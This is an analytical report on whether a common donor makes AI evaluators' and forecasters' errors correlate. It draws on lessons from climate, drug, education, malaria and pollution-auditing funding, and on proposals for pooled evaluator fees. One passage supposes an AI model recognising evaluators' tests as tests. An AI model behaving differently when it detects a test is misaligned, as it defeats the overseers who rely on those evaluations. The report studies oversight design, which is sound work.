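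The funded groups' shared arguments matter for readers who count opinions. If two AI evaluators call a model safe for the same reason, a single flaw in that reasoning undermines both judgements, whereas if their reasons differ, the other argument still stands. Comparing only the overseers' conclusions would miss this difference.

It is also unclear which way the influence ran. DeSmog acknowledges that groups may have attracted the donors because they were already making the right arguments. Farrell gave a similar explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*, saying that the money goes to groups near the centre of the network because they are better organised and better connected. Both explanations describe donors selecting groups, which doesn't rule out the donors influencing them afterwards.

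In a second paper, *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) mapped links between the same 164 organisations through 4,556 people, such as board members who served on more than one of them. He measured how central each organisation was by how often it lay on the shortest path between two others. Organisations that received money from ExxonMobil or the Kochs were significantly more central.

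Neither the amount of money nor a group's total assets made a detectable difference. Farrell concludes that having any tie to these donors mattered, because it signalled entry to a smaller circle. Alternatively, donors may have given to groups already in the circle, with the amount depending on something else. Either way, the result complicates any comparison of AI grants by size. If grants also work as introductions, a small one might do nearly as much as a large one to bring a group into the circle of people who advise, review and hire each other.

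A critic of Farrell's study at Philanthropy Daily doubted that grants from ExxonMobil were a good measure of corporate control, and guessed that the grants had declined substantially. Farrell acknowledges that many of the organisations had corporate money from many different sources. Some of the groups he counts as unfunded may therefore have had similar backers, in which case his study understates the difference between funded and unfunded groups. A study of AI overseers could understate the difference in the same way if it treated METR as unconnected to Coefficient and money from Coefficient had reached METR through RAND.

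*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to link particular sceptical claims to money from ten important donors, but had only 14 observations after combining two datasets. With 14 observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With the nine overseers whose funding this report compared, it would have to exceed about 0.67. A comparison of that size could easily miss a moderate effect of funding on AI overseers.

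The climate groups resemble AI policy institutes in some ways, since they have overlapping staff, write for the same legislators and depend on donors with strong views. They resemble evaluators much less, because a think tank can choose a convenient argument from many, while an evaluator that runs a test may get a result it didn't want. The evaluator still chooses the test, though, and drug trials show how much that choice can matter.

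### Trials paid for by the manufacturer

The largest body of evidence about funding and results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, you would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to find the same. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Too few papers covered side effects to tell whether harm was also played down in sponsored studies.

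The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so sloppy research is an unlikely explanation for their results. A company can run a careful trial and still improve its chances of a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival, or with a good rival at too low a dose. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. The written conclusions also agreed with the results less often in the sponsored studies than in the others.

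Companies may sponsor trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which could explain part of the difference without any bias. The review can't completely separate this selection from bias. It suggests that meeting a checklist of good methods wouldn't show that an AI evaluator is unbiased. An evaluator could register its plan in advance, analyse the results correctly and publish everything, but still have chosen tasks that seemed important because of its funder's preferred threat model.

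A drug company wants its product to look good, so readers know which way to correct for its influence. A foundation with a worldview usually wants the right answer, and has beliefs about what that answer will be. Its grantees may feel less pressure in any single study, and it might even welcome a surprising result.

But a mild bias from a common donor's worldview can do more damage to a group's combined judgement than strong biases from competing sponsors. Suppose two drug makers each pay for a trial that compares their drugs, and each trial exaggerates the benefit of the sponsor's own drug by 10 points. The errors are in opposite directions, so the average is correct. Now suppose one foundation pays two forecasting groups, and each group's estimate leans 3 points towards the foundation's opinion. Each forecast is less biased than either trial, but the average is wrong by 3 points, and the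 agreement between the groups makes it look reliable.

AI developers are the closest equivalent of the drug companies, because they have products to sell and supply the access that evaluators need. The review is therefore a better guide to what might happen if developers paid for their own evaluations than to the effects of philanthropic grants. A foundation that holds shares in one developer is somewhere between a developer and a foundation with no such stake.

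### Foundations with a view about schools

The Gates Foundation and the Broad Foundation, set up by the businessman Eli Broad, both wanted American schools to measure teachers' performance and act on the results. To study the outcome, Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange compared the foundations' grants with the policy positions and research cited in national debates, including testimony to Congress. They also interviewed foundation insiders. They reported this work in *"Singing from the Same Hymnbook" at Gates and Broad* (2015) and later publications.

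They found that groups funded by these foundations tended to support the same ideas, especially judging teachers partly by their pupils' test scores, and to rely on overlapping research. This case resembles AI policy more closely than corporate giving does, because the donors were philanthropists with a theory about how to improve the world and the grantees were institutes and advocacy groups that officials listened to.

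The main weakness is that the foundations openly looked for groups that would promote these reforms, so selection would produce agreement among grantees. The federal government also encouraged the reforms. From 2009, its Race to the Top programme offered money to states that tied teacher evaluations to pupils' progress, which gave groups without foundation grants a reason to take up the subject too. Witnesses at hearings are also selected, since congressional committees decide whom to invite.

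The Gates Foundation later tested these ideas on a large scale by paying for a programme in several school districts and charter school networks that tried to raise achievement by measuring and rewarding good teaching. It also paid RAND and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. Their 2018 report found that the programme, though well funded, had not achieved its goals for pupils. The shared enthusiasm for the ideas had therefore been at least partly mistaken.

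On the other hand, the evaluators used their funder's money to publish a disappointing result about one of its favourite ideas. This is only one case, and RAND could risk annoying a donor more easily than a small institute could. Still, it suggests that a common funder can help to spread an error and also pay for the work that exposes it. The difference may be due to the task. The advocacy groups had to argue for a policy, while RAND had to compare test scores with those of similar schools, which made it harder to fit the answer to the funder's beliefs.

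### The malaria memo

Malaria research is the closest parallel to AI safety, because a single foundation became the dominant philanthropic funder of a small community of experts. In February 2008, the New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi complained to the organisation's head that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance risked narrowing the range of scientists' opinions.

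Kochi's argument was more about reviewers than about orders from the donor. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists belonged to a "cartel" in which each person's research money was linked to the others'. He said they all had a reason to protect each other's work, so independent reviews of research proposals were becoming hard to get.

In a small field, all of a paper's reviewers can share a funder even if nobody chose friendly reviewers. If 40 of a field's 50 qualified reviewers have grants from one foundation, an editor who picks three at random has about a 50% chance of picking only grantees. AI evaluation is a small field too, so the same could happen there.

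Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health work, rejected Kochi's conclusions. He said the foundation didn't second-guess the scientists it supported or "hold captive" the research partnerships it backed, and that it encouraged a lot of external review. His reply addresses interference by the foundation but is less convincing on Kochi's point about reviewers, because external reviewers may also be grantees.

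Kochi also complained that the foundation might take over the World Health Organization's role in setting policy, so he was defending his employer's authority as well as scientific diversity. The memo is one official's account of a field he knew well. He did not compare the opinions of funded and unfunded scientists, or show that any proposal received a favourable review because of a shared donor.

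One dispute behind the memo was whether to give babies preventive malaria drugs at their routine vaccinations. Kochi thought the case for this was becoming less clear, and said that scientists backed by the foundation had aggressively resisted his organisation's doubts. In 2010, the World Health Organization recommended the treatment for parts of Africa with enough malaria and not too much drug resistance. The scientists may have been right, but that would not answer Kochi's complaint about reviewers, since a field with poor independent review can still be correct about a particular drug.

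A series of randomised trials settled the question, because researchers could count how many babies got malaria. Even scientists with one funder, one opinion and no independent reviewers would have had trouble hiding a treatment that failed. AI overseers have few such outcomes to count, so they could all be wrong for years before anyone could show it.

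## Whether arm's-length grants and more funders help

People who worry about common funders usually propose one of two remedies. Arm's-length grantmaking keeps the donor but structures the grant so that the donor can't choose, steer or punish particular findings. Funder diversification spreads the income of an overseer, or of a whole field, over donors who decide separately. The best evidence on arm's-length payment comes from pollution auditing, where researchers could remeasure a factory's emissions to check whether the auditor had reported them truthfully.

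### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The rules let the state disqualify auditors who cheat, but the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so auditors were presumably making up some readings.

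Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for some factories and not others. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of these, chosen at random, followed a new scheme, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The scheme had four parts:

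- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per factory.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

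To see how auditors behaved under the old system, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the factories outside the scheme, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limits, but auditors had reported nearly 85% as within them. The false passes tended to be just inside the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a wide one. About 37% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of the back-checks.

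The new scheme cut false passes by about 80% and auditors' average under-reporting by nearly 70%. Factories responded by polluting less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall in emissions at 28%. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment for its whole audit scheme, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice about who audits which factory. Factories now pay a fixed price for audits.

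Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new scheme, in which the factory no longer chose and paid its auditor. The scheme therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They doubt that some parts would do much alone. A flat fee from a pool, for example, would still let factories shop for a lenient auditor unless someone else assigned the auditors. So the trial doesn't show that pooled money by itself makes auditors honest.

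### The pool as a common funder

One pool paid for all audits under the new scheme, making it a common funder, and the auditors' reports became more accurate. A common funder can evidently avoid this kind of shared error if it has no stake in the findings, doesn't choose the judges and doesn't pay more for favorable findings.

Under the old system, by contrast, one audit team could work for up to 15 factories a year, each of which paid separately. Every payer wanted a pass, so the auditors' errors went in the same direction even though their income came from many sources. An AI evaluator that earned its fees in equal parts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have much the same problem.

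The trial can't show whether auditors with different funders make different mistakes, because it changed the auditors' relationship with the factories, not how much the auditors differed from one another. The back-checkers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. If their instruments had all read 10% too low, the back-checks would have confirmed the wrong figures, and an auditor with a more accurate instrument could have lost pay for disagreeing.

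This is a minor worry with pollution, because people understand the measurements well, but it could be serious with AI. Suppose a fund gave evaluators a bonus for matching a second evaluator's results, and the AI model could recognise both evaluators' tests as tests. An evaluator who devised a test that the model couldn't recognise would get different results and lose the bonus.

The researchers also invited every certified auditor to join the pool, whereas foundations usually select particular grantees. When the researchers had more willing auditors than they needed, they assigned factories at random, in proportion to each audit firm's capacity. The trial therefore removed the payer's power to choose its judges, a power that most arm's-length grants leave in place.

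### Sponsors on both sides

The Health Effects Institute, a research nonprofit, is a long-running example of arm's-length funding in science. A 1977 US law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had poor relations and produced "dueling, defensive science", according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). In 1980 they founded the institute together and agreed to share its costs. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The vehicle makers typically match the agency's money.

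The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. One runs competitions and chooses the studies, and the other reviews the finished work. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, along with the review committee's commentary. It takes no policy positions because the board worries that people would see later findings as attempts to defend those positions.

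This arrangement makes it hard for a sponsor to reward or punish a particular finding. It limits sponsors' influence over the choice of questions much less, since they help set the priorities in each five-year plan. Sponsors could also decline to renew their funding when a plan ends, so a researcher who thinks that far ahead might still worry about displeasing them.

The institute's sponsors, vehicle makers and a regulator, have roughly opposite interests. Evidence that exhaust fumes are harmful supports regulation, which costs vehicle makers money, while the regulator may be too keen on evidence that supports its rules. If either side pressured the institute, the other would have a reason to object. Two foundations that both give because they fear AI catastrophes wouldn't balance each other this way.

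The institute also sometimes pays several groups to study the same question. It held a competition to choose three teams to study whether very low levels of pollution do harm. The teams studied 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Using separate populations reduces the risk that everyone relies on the same misleading data, although the same committee reviewed all three studies. OpenAI's four assessors, by contrast, mostly do separate jobs.

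There is no comparison group for any of this, and Greenbaum was the institute's president when he described its success. But AI's main common funder, Coefficient Giving, has some familiarity with the model. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists it under its former name, Open Philanthropy, as one of a few supporters of special projects, along with ExxonMobil.

### Proposals for paying AI evaluators

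*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* uses the institute as one of five models for funding licensed AI evaluators. It also cites the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate securities and could switch to another agency if they didn't like the rating. As a result, securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings.

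Under the proposal, AI companies would have to pay fees into a pool. One body would license the evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, pay the evaluators and assign them to companies. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any role in governing the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator wouldn't pay evaluators more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. It also wouldn't see the findings, because knowing them might affect its impartiality.

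The fees have to be compulsory for this to work. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts, shows the weakness of a voluntary scheme. Meta put $130 million into a trust over six years and can't take the money back, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. But the board needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time.

A compulsory pool would stop AI companies from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would also pay every licensed evaluator from the same source. Sharing a funder matters more here than it did in Gujarat, because Kalkar and colleagues want the administrator to assign work by competence instead of at random, and to use reviews of an evaluator's past work when deciding its future assignments. That makes sense when some evaluators know about hacking and others about biology. But if the reviewers judge quality by the methods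 most evaluators already use, a group with unusual methods will get less work, and newcomers will copy the groups that get more.

The proposal has some protection against this. It would rotate assignments among equally qualified evaluators, have a committee of fixed-term members oversee the process, and give part of the money to new entrants. A reserve would also pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. The reserve could do the most to expose shared errors, provided that the second evaluator used a different method, since repeating a flawed test exactly would only make its result look more reliable.

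Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that could apply even while companies pay their auditors directly. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

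Most of these rules concern the link between the auditor and the company. Disclosure could help with donors too, since a reader who learned that one foundation supplied most of three auditors' income could give less weight to their agreement. Auditors would need to disclose the amounts as well as the donors' names. The rules would also need to cover donors who own shares in AI companies, which METR's current rule doesn't.

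Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, AI companies, investors and insurers to fund research on the quality of audits. That research would be valuable, but a philanthropist who funded it might also be funding the auditors, in which case the auditors and the researchers assessing their work would share a funder.

Fees can't solve the problem for every overseer. Epoch AI's trend data and GovAI's policy research don't assess any one company, so it would be hard to work out whom to charge. But if evaluators moved to fees while forecasters stayed with philanthropy, the two groups would at least no longer share a funder.

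### Longer grants, endowments and outside reviewers

Foundations can reduce their control over grantees without a new law by giving general support instead of paying for particular projects. Coefficient already does this for GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute. The grantee can then choose its own questions, although it may still wonder which ones the funder would like.

Longer grants reduce the share of time that grantees spend close to a renewal decision. If a group becomes cautious in the last six months of each grant, it is cautious for 25% of a two-year grant and 10% of a five-year one. An endowment could remove renewal altogether, but GovAI, which spent $11.9 million in 2025, would need about $298 million to cover that amount every year by spending 4% of the endowment. That is roughly three quarters of what Coefficient publicly gave to all of AI safety in 2025. A ten-year fund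 would cost at most $119 million, but GovAI would have to look for money again as the fund ran out.

A funder can also let outside reviewers choose the grants. This prevents its staff from rejecting a proposal because they dislike the likely conclusion. It helps less if the funder picks reviewers who think like its staff, or if most qualified reviewers already hold its grants.

None of these arrangements undoes the funder's initial choice of whom to support. Suppose a funder receives 20 applications, half from groups that hold view A and half from groups that hold view B, and gives endowments to nine A-groups and one B-group. The ten groups then have no reason to please the funder and may report exactly what they think, but nine of them will still hold A. A new head of the programme could have corrected the imbalance fairly soon if the grants had lasted two years, whereas the endowments would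 preserve it for decades, along with any group that turned out to do poor work.

A lottery would deal with selection more directly. The funder would set a minimum standard and draw the winners at random from the applicants who met it. If all 20 groups in the example qualified, the ten winners would include five A-groups on average. The funder would sometimes miss the best applicant, which matters when good evaluators are scarce. A lottery also can't help groups that never apply because they expect the standard to exclude them.

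### How much separate donors could add

Even giving every overseer a different funder would remove only the error correlation that funding causes. Suppose five overseers' errors correlate at 0.4, with 0.2 coming from their common funder and 0.2 from other shared causes, such as training, evidence and methods. By the effective-number formula, the five are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. If each gets a separate funder, the correlation falls to 0.2 and they are equivalent to 2.8 independent judges, which is still 2.2 short of five because of the other shared causes.

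Having separate donors is still worthwhile. At a correlation of 0.4, any number of overseers is worth at most 2.5 independent judges, so five overseers with separate donors would do better than a hundred that share one.

Much of the benefit comes from the second donor. If one donor funds three of the overseers and another funds the other two, only four of the ten possible pairs share a donor. The average correlation is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 4/10 = 0.28.

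| How the five overseers are funded | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| One donor for all five | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Two donors, for three and two | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| Three donors, for two, two and one | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| A separate donor for each | 0.20 | 2.8 |

The 0.2 attributed to funding is invented. If the common funder added only 0.05 to a correlation of 0.2 from other causes, separate donors would raise the effective number from 2.5 to 2.8, and the same effort might do more good elsewhere. The table also assumes that the donors think independently. If two donors' outlooks correlated at 0.5 because they hire similar people and read the same research, the effective number would be about 2.1, and the second donor would provide less than half of the benefit shown in the table.

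### Minority shares and a second large grantmaker

Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one, to help grantees that want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

A strict limit would be drastic for a group as dependent as Epoch AI. Excluding contracts, Epoch has received $47.8 million from Coefficient and $2.2 million from other donors. If it had capped Coefficient's share of its donations at half, and the other donors had still given $2.2 million, it would have received $4.4 million instead of $50 million. To keep the $50 million, it would have needed the other donors to give over 11 times as much.

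Limiting each donor to a minority share of a group's income mainly protects the group against losing one donor. It does not ensure that overseers differ from each other. If five groups each got a fifth of their income from each of the same five donors, every group's funding would look diverse, but all five would answer to the same people.

The effect of sharing several donors depends on how groups respond to them. If the donors' slants partly cancel out within every group, an average of the groups' forecasts will improve about as much as if each group had its own donor. But sharing donors can be worse for detecting dangers. Suppose two donors each dislike tests for a different 5% of dangers. A group funded by both might run any test that at least one of them would pay for, or it might avoid every test that either dislikes, and leave out 10% of dangers. If all the groups were this cautious,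 nobody would test for those dangers, whereas if some groups relied on one donor and some on the other, somebody could test for each danger.

That is one argument for having two organisations of Coefficient's size instead of one twice as big. Another is that if one of them dropped a group, the other could provide most of the group's funding, which almost no current donor could do. Two separate teams may also catch more of each other's mistakes than the same people would in a single office. Coefficient would not have to shrink as long as there was new money for the second organisation.

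Critics reply that a new grantmaker would probably hire from Coefficient or from the same small community, and its inexperienced staff would choose worse grants at first. They also worry that having more funders makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project, such as a test that teaches people how to make a weapon. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of five independent funders approves it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

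By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps good projects that most funders misjudge. If each funder independently has a 30% chance of backing such a project, the chance that it gets money rises from 30% with one funder to 83% with five. Funders can warn each other about a dangerous project, though frequent consultation would bring back some of the correlation. Having a few large funders that discuss possible harms but otherwise decide alone seems a reasonable compromise.

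Coefficient Giving agrees that other funders could correct its blind spots. It also tells donors who ask for advice that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. This could well be true, because Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff think are excellent. But the estimate relies on the same staff's judgement of what is valuable, so donors who follow the advice fill real funding gaps without adding an independent view of what to fund.

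### New money and its ties

Longview Philanthropy is the most obvious source of a second opinion on what to fund, since its own staff choose its funds' grants and its giving is growing fast. Adding a funder that chooses its own grants is more useful for diversification than adding ten donors who use the same list of recommendations.

Much larger sums may come from the AI companies' founders and employees. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees of the leading developers will become rich when their companies go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects too much of this money to go to too few groups. He is writing about political advocacy in Washington, where he counts only a handful of AI safety organisations with the staff and contacts to use large donations. Groups that attract money build connections and a track record, which help them attract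 more, while donors who dislike those groups' strategy may not give at all.

Leicht's main example is a draft federal law from June 2026 that would have strengthened the safety rules for frontier AI but overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and one ran advertisements against a congresswoman who had proposed it. Leicht admits he liked the draft. He doubts it would have passed anyway, but thinks politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will now be more reluctant to share them. He doesn't blame the groups for choosing a strategy, but he wants donors to start building other groups before the money arrives.

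Overseers could have the same problem. If ten newly rich donors all give to METR, its funding becomes more diverse but the number of evaluators stays the same. Donors would have to spend some of the money on new evaluators, preferably ones that use different methods.

METR's rules would stop it from taking most of this money directly. But an Anthropic engineer could still help pay for its work by donating to Longview's pooled funds, which support METR, unless the rules also cover donors to those funds. If the engineer can't influence the funds' grants, the risk to METR's independence is small. It would grow if the funds came to rely on a few such donors.

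A group funded by 20 Anthropic employees is still in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors, because all its donors own shares in the company it might criticise. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also reduce all the donors' wealth at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict over OpenAI.

Combining arm's-length grants with more funders might help somewhat. Donors with Anthropic shares would prefer mild reports on Anthropic and perhaps harsh ones on OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation would prefer the opposite. A fund that needed money from both could resist favouring either company, as the Health Effects Institute may do with its sponsors. But this would not help on questions where the companies share an interest, such as whether the law should slow down the whole industry.

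Replacing one shared donor with several tied to AI companies would therefore reduce one kind of error and might add another. To compare them, set the variance of a single overseer's error at 1:

- One shared donor: with a correlation of 0.4, the average of five overseers' estimates has an error variance of 0.52.
- Five donors tied to AI companies: the correlation falls to 0.2 and the variance to 0.36. But if the ties also push every estimate towards reassurance by an amount b, the average squared error becomes 0.36 + b².

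The second arrangement is worse than a shared donor with no fixed slant once b is greater than 0.4, because b² is then greater than 0.16, the whole gain from diversification. Assuming no fixed slant is generous to Good Ventures, which has an indirect stake in Anthropic and may also lean towards alarm because of its reasons for giving.

Government money would avoid the link to company shares. The British AI Security Institute already supports METR, and officials who worry mainly about misuse might pay for tests that philanthropists neglect. But governments also prefer certain answers, especially when they want AI investment, and a change of policy could cut every grantee's funding at once. Leicht describes current American AI policy as erratic. Most overseers would benefit from having a government as a second or third funder, but it would be risky for them to rely on one alone.

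### What diversification costs

Each extra donor takes up time. If each donor requires three weeks of a director's work a year for proposals, meetings and reports, five donors take 15 weeks. In a group of 20 people, the director would otherwise spend that time hiring evaluators or checking their reports. Five small grants for specific projects may also leave the group less free to choose its own questions than one large general grant would.

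Losing expert advice could do more harm. Coefficient has funded AI safety for about a decade, and its staff may notice a badly designed test that a new donor would fund. In the example with five overseers, separate donors reduce the variance of the average error from 0.52 to 0.36. That gain disappears if less capable donors raise each overseer's error variance by more than 44% (0.52/0.36 = 1.44). With only two donors, the limit is about 23%.

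A common funder could get some of the same benefit without waiting for other donors by paying its grantees to work differently from each other. If this reduced the correlation due to other shared causes from 0.2 to 0.1, the five overseers would be worth 2.3 independent judges instead of 1.9, almost as many as with a second donor. The funder would have to support methods that its own staff find unpromising for long enough to learn whether they catch anything the usual tests miss.

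## Tests that would tell dependence from honest agreement

The benefit of separate donors depends on how much of the correlation between overseers' errors comes from funding, which nobody has measured. Researchers could measure it in several ways, but the better studies need private data from funders and forecasters, or a lot of evaluators' time.

### Why the usual evidence is weak

Critics most often cite overlapping donor lists. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports developers publish about their models) to the evaluators and their funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. Funding for the outside evaluators was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. This confirms that evaluators share funders but doesn't establish that they make the same errors. The map would still help in deciding which pairs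 of evaluators to compare.

Matching conclusions are also poor evidence of dependence. Suppose two overseers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of questions. Two others who are each right only 70% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.5, will agree on 79%. Anyone who used agreement rates to detect dependence would wrongly suspect the first pair.

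A report that criticises a developer may not show that an evaluator is independent, though the evaluator's defenders often cite such reports. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the media and AI company founders reward dramatic findings about what a new model can do, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for them. An evaluator's incentives may therefore favour an alarming report.

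### Errors on resolved forecasts

The most direct test of shared error would compare forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a promising source of data, since some of its members work for overseers. Researchers could check whether two panellists' errors are more alike when their employers share a main funder. They would leave out pairs who have worked together and match the rest on forecasting method. The institute would have to link each forecast to an employer, which it could do without publishing names.

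More closely correlated errors among pairs with a common funder would support dependence. Finding no difference would count against it only if the study was precise enough to rule out an increase in correlation that matters, such as 0.1.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, made a similar comparison using data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions. They adjusted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so the teams may not have caused the difference. But the result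 suggests researchers should record who reads whose drafts as well as who uses which method.

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, you need about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

questions that both forecasters have answered. The function arctanh rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same whatever their size. Comparing two correlations takes more questions, because both estimates are uncertain. You replace arctanh(r) with the difference between the two rescaled correlations and double the squared term.

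| What the study must detect | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.5, compared with zero | 29 |
| A correlation of 0.2, compared with zero | 194 |
| The difference between 0.5 and 0.2 | 134 for each pair |
| The difference between 0.3 and 0.2 | 1,380 for each pair |

The last row is probably the most realistic. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so a funder that raised the figure from 0.2 to 0.3 would have a large effect. The institute's 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025. Using many pairs of panellists would help, but less than using the same number of independent pairs, because the pairs share members and everyone answers the same questions.

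Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones. Suppose 200 questions come in batches of ten, each batch about one benchmark, and each forecaster's errors within a batch correlate at 0.5. The 200 questions are then only about as useful for detecting a link between two forecasters as 62 unrelated questions would be.

Shared evidence is the main confounder. In a simple model from *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), each forecaster's error is a weighted sum of one part due to public evidence and another due to private evidence. If both parts have equal weight and variance, two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5 without any common funder. A funder that picked well-informed groups would also end up with more correlated grantees, because *Partial Information Framework* (2015) found that the best-informed forecasters in its data had more information in common with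 the others. AI tools could also correlate overseers' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' language models on 568 questions, and two overseers that relied on such models could show much of the same correlation.

Question difficulty is hard to allow for. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed tests of 72 language models that seemed to make the same mistakes far more often than expected. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

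But this correction can also hide real dependence. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 programs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, including 40 that used the same type of algorithm. When they analysed those 40 alone, the programs seemed to err independently, because any question they all got wrong looked like a hard question. The correlation appeared only after they added programs of other types. A study of overseers from one funding network could miss dependence in the same way, so it would need to include forecasters from outside the network. The researchers should also choose their correction in advance, since Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough one can account for any pattern of shared errors without any dependence.

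A much easier check, which needs only a few questions, is to compare how much overseers' forecasts differ from each other with how much they differ from the outcome. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that financial analysts' predictions of company earnings differed far less from each other than from the actual results. If overseers' forecasts all fell within three months of each other and missed the actual date by two years, you might suspect herding. However, a surprise that nobody could have foreseen would produce the same pattern, and the check wouldn't show that the funder was the cause.

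Even a large and careful forecast study couldn't separate selection from influence, because a funder that chose people with similar views would produce the same correlation as one that changed people's views. Following panellists who changed employer, or whose employer changed funder, would help tell the two apart.

### Before and after a funding shock

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because its grantees lost their funder for reasons unrelated to what they had published. Researchers could collect everything that former grantees and similar groups published in the two years before and after the collapse. They could then compare how publications changed at groups that lost much of their income and at groups that had no FTX money.

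The comparison group matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. Suppose the former grantees' share of text about losing control of AI rose from 30% to 45%, while the other groups' share rose from 30% to 42%. ChatGPT and other common causes could account for 12 points of the rise, which leaves three that might be due to funding. Researchers could track several measures:

- the share of each group's text about each threat model
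- how closely its wording matches the funder's own writing, using the kind of word-count score that Bertrand and colleagues applied to comments on federal rules
- the probabilities and dates it gives for particular events
- how often it criticises its funder, or a developer in which its funder has a stake.

The first two measure shared focus. The probabilities and dates could reveal shared errors once the answers are known, and the criticism is evidence about leniency. Researchers should leave out grant applications and passages that quote a call for proposals, because these would resemble the funder's writing whatever the group believed.

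If the fund influenced its grantees, they would have moved away from its priorities and towards those of their next funder, while the other groups would not. Similar changes in both kinds of group would be evidence against influence. But the fund operated for less than a year, so its grantees had little time to adapt to it, and finding no change would be weak evidence about a funder that has supported groups for a decade. The main confounder is that ChatGPT may have affected the two kinds of group differently. If the fund favoured groups that follow the newest models closely, those groups would probably have reacted more to ChatGPT whether or not it had funded them.

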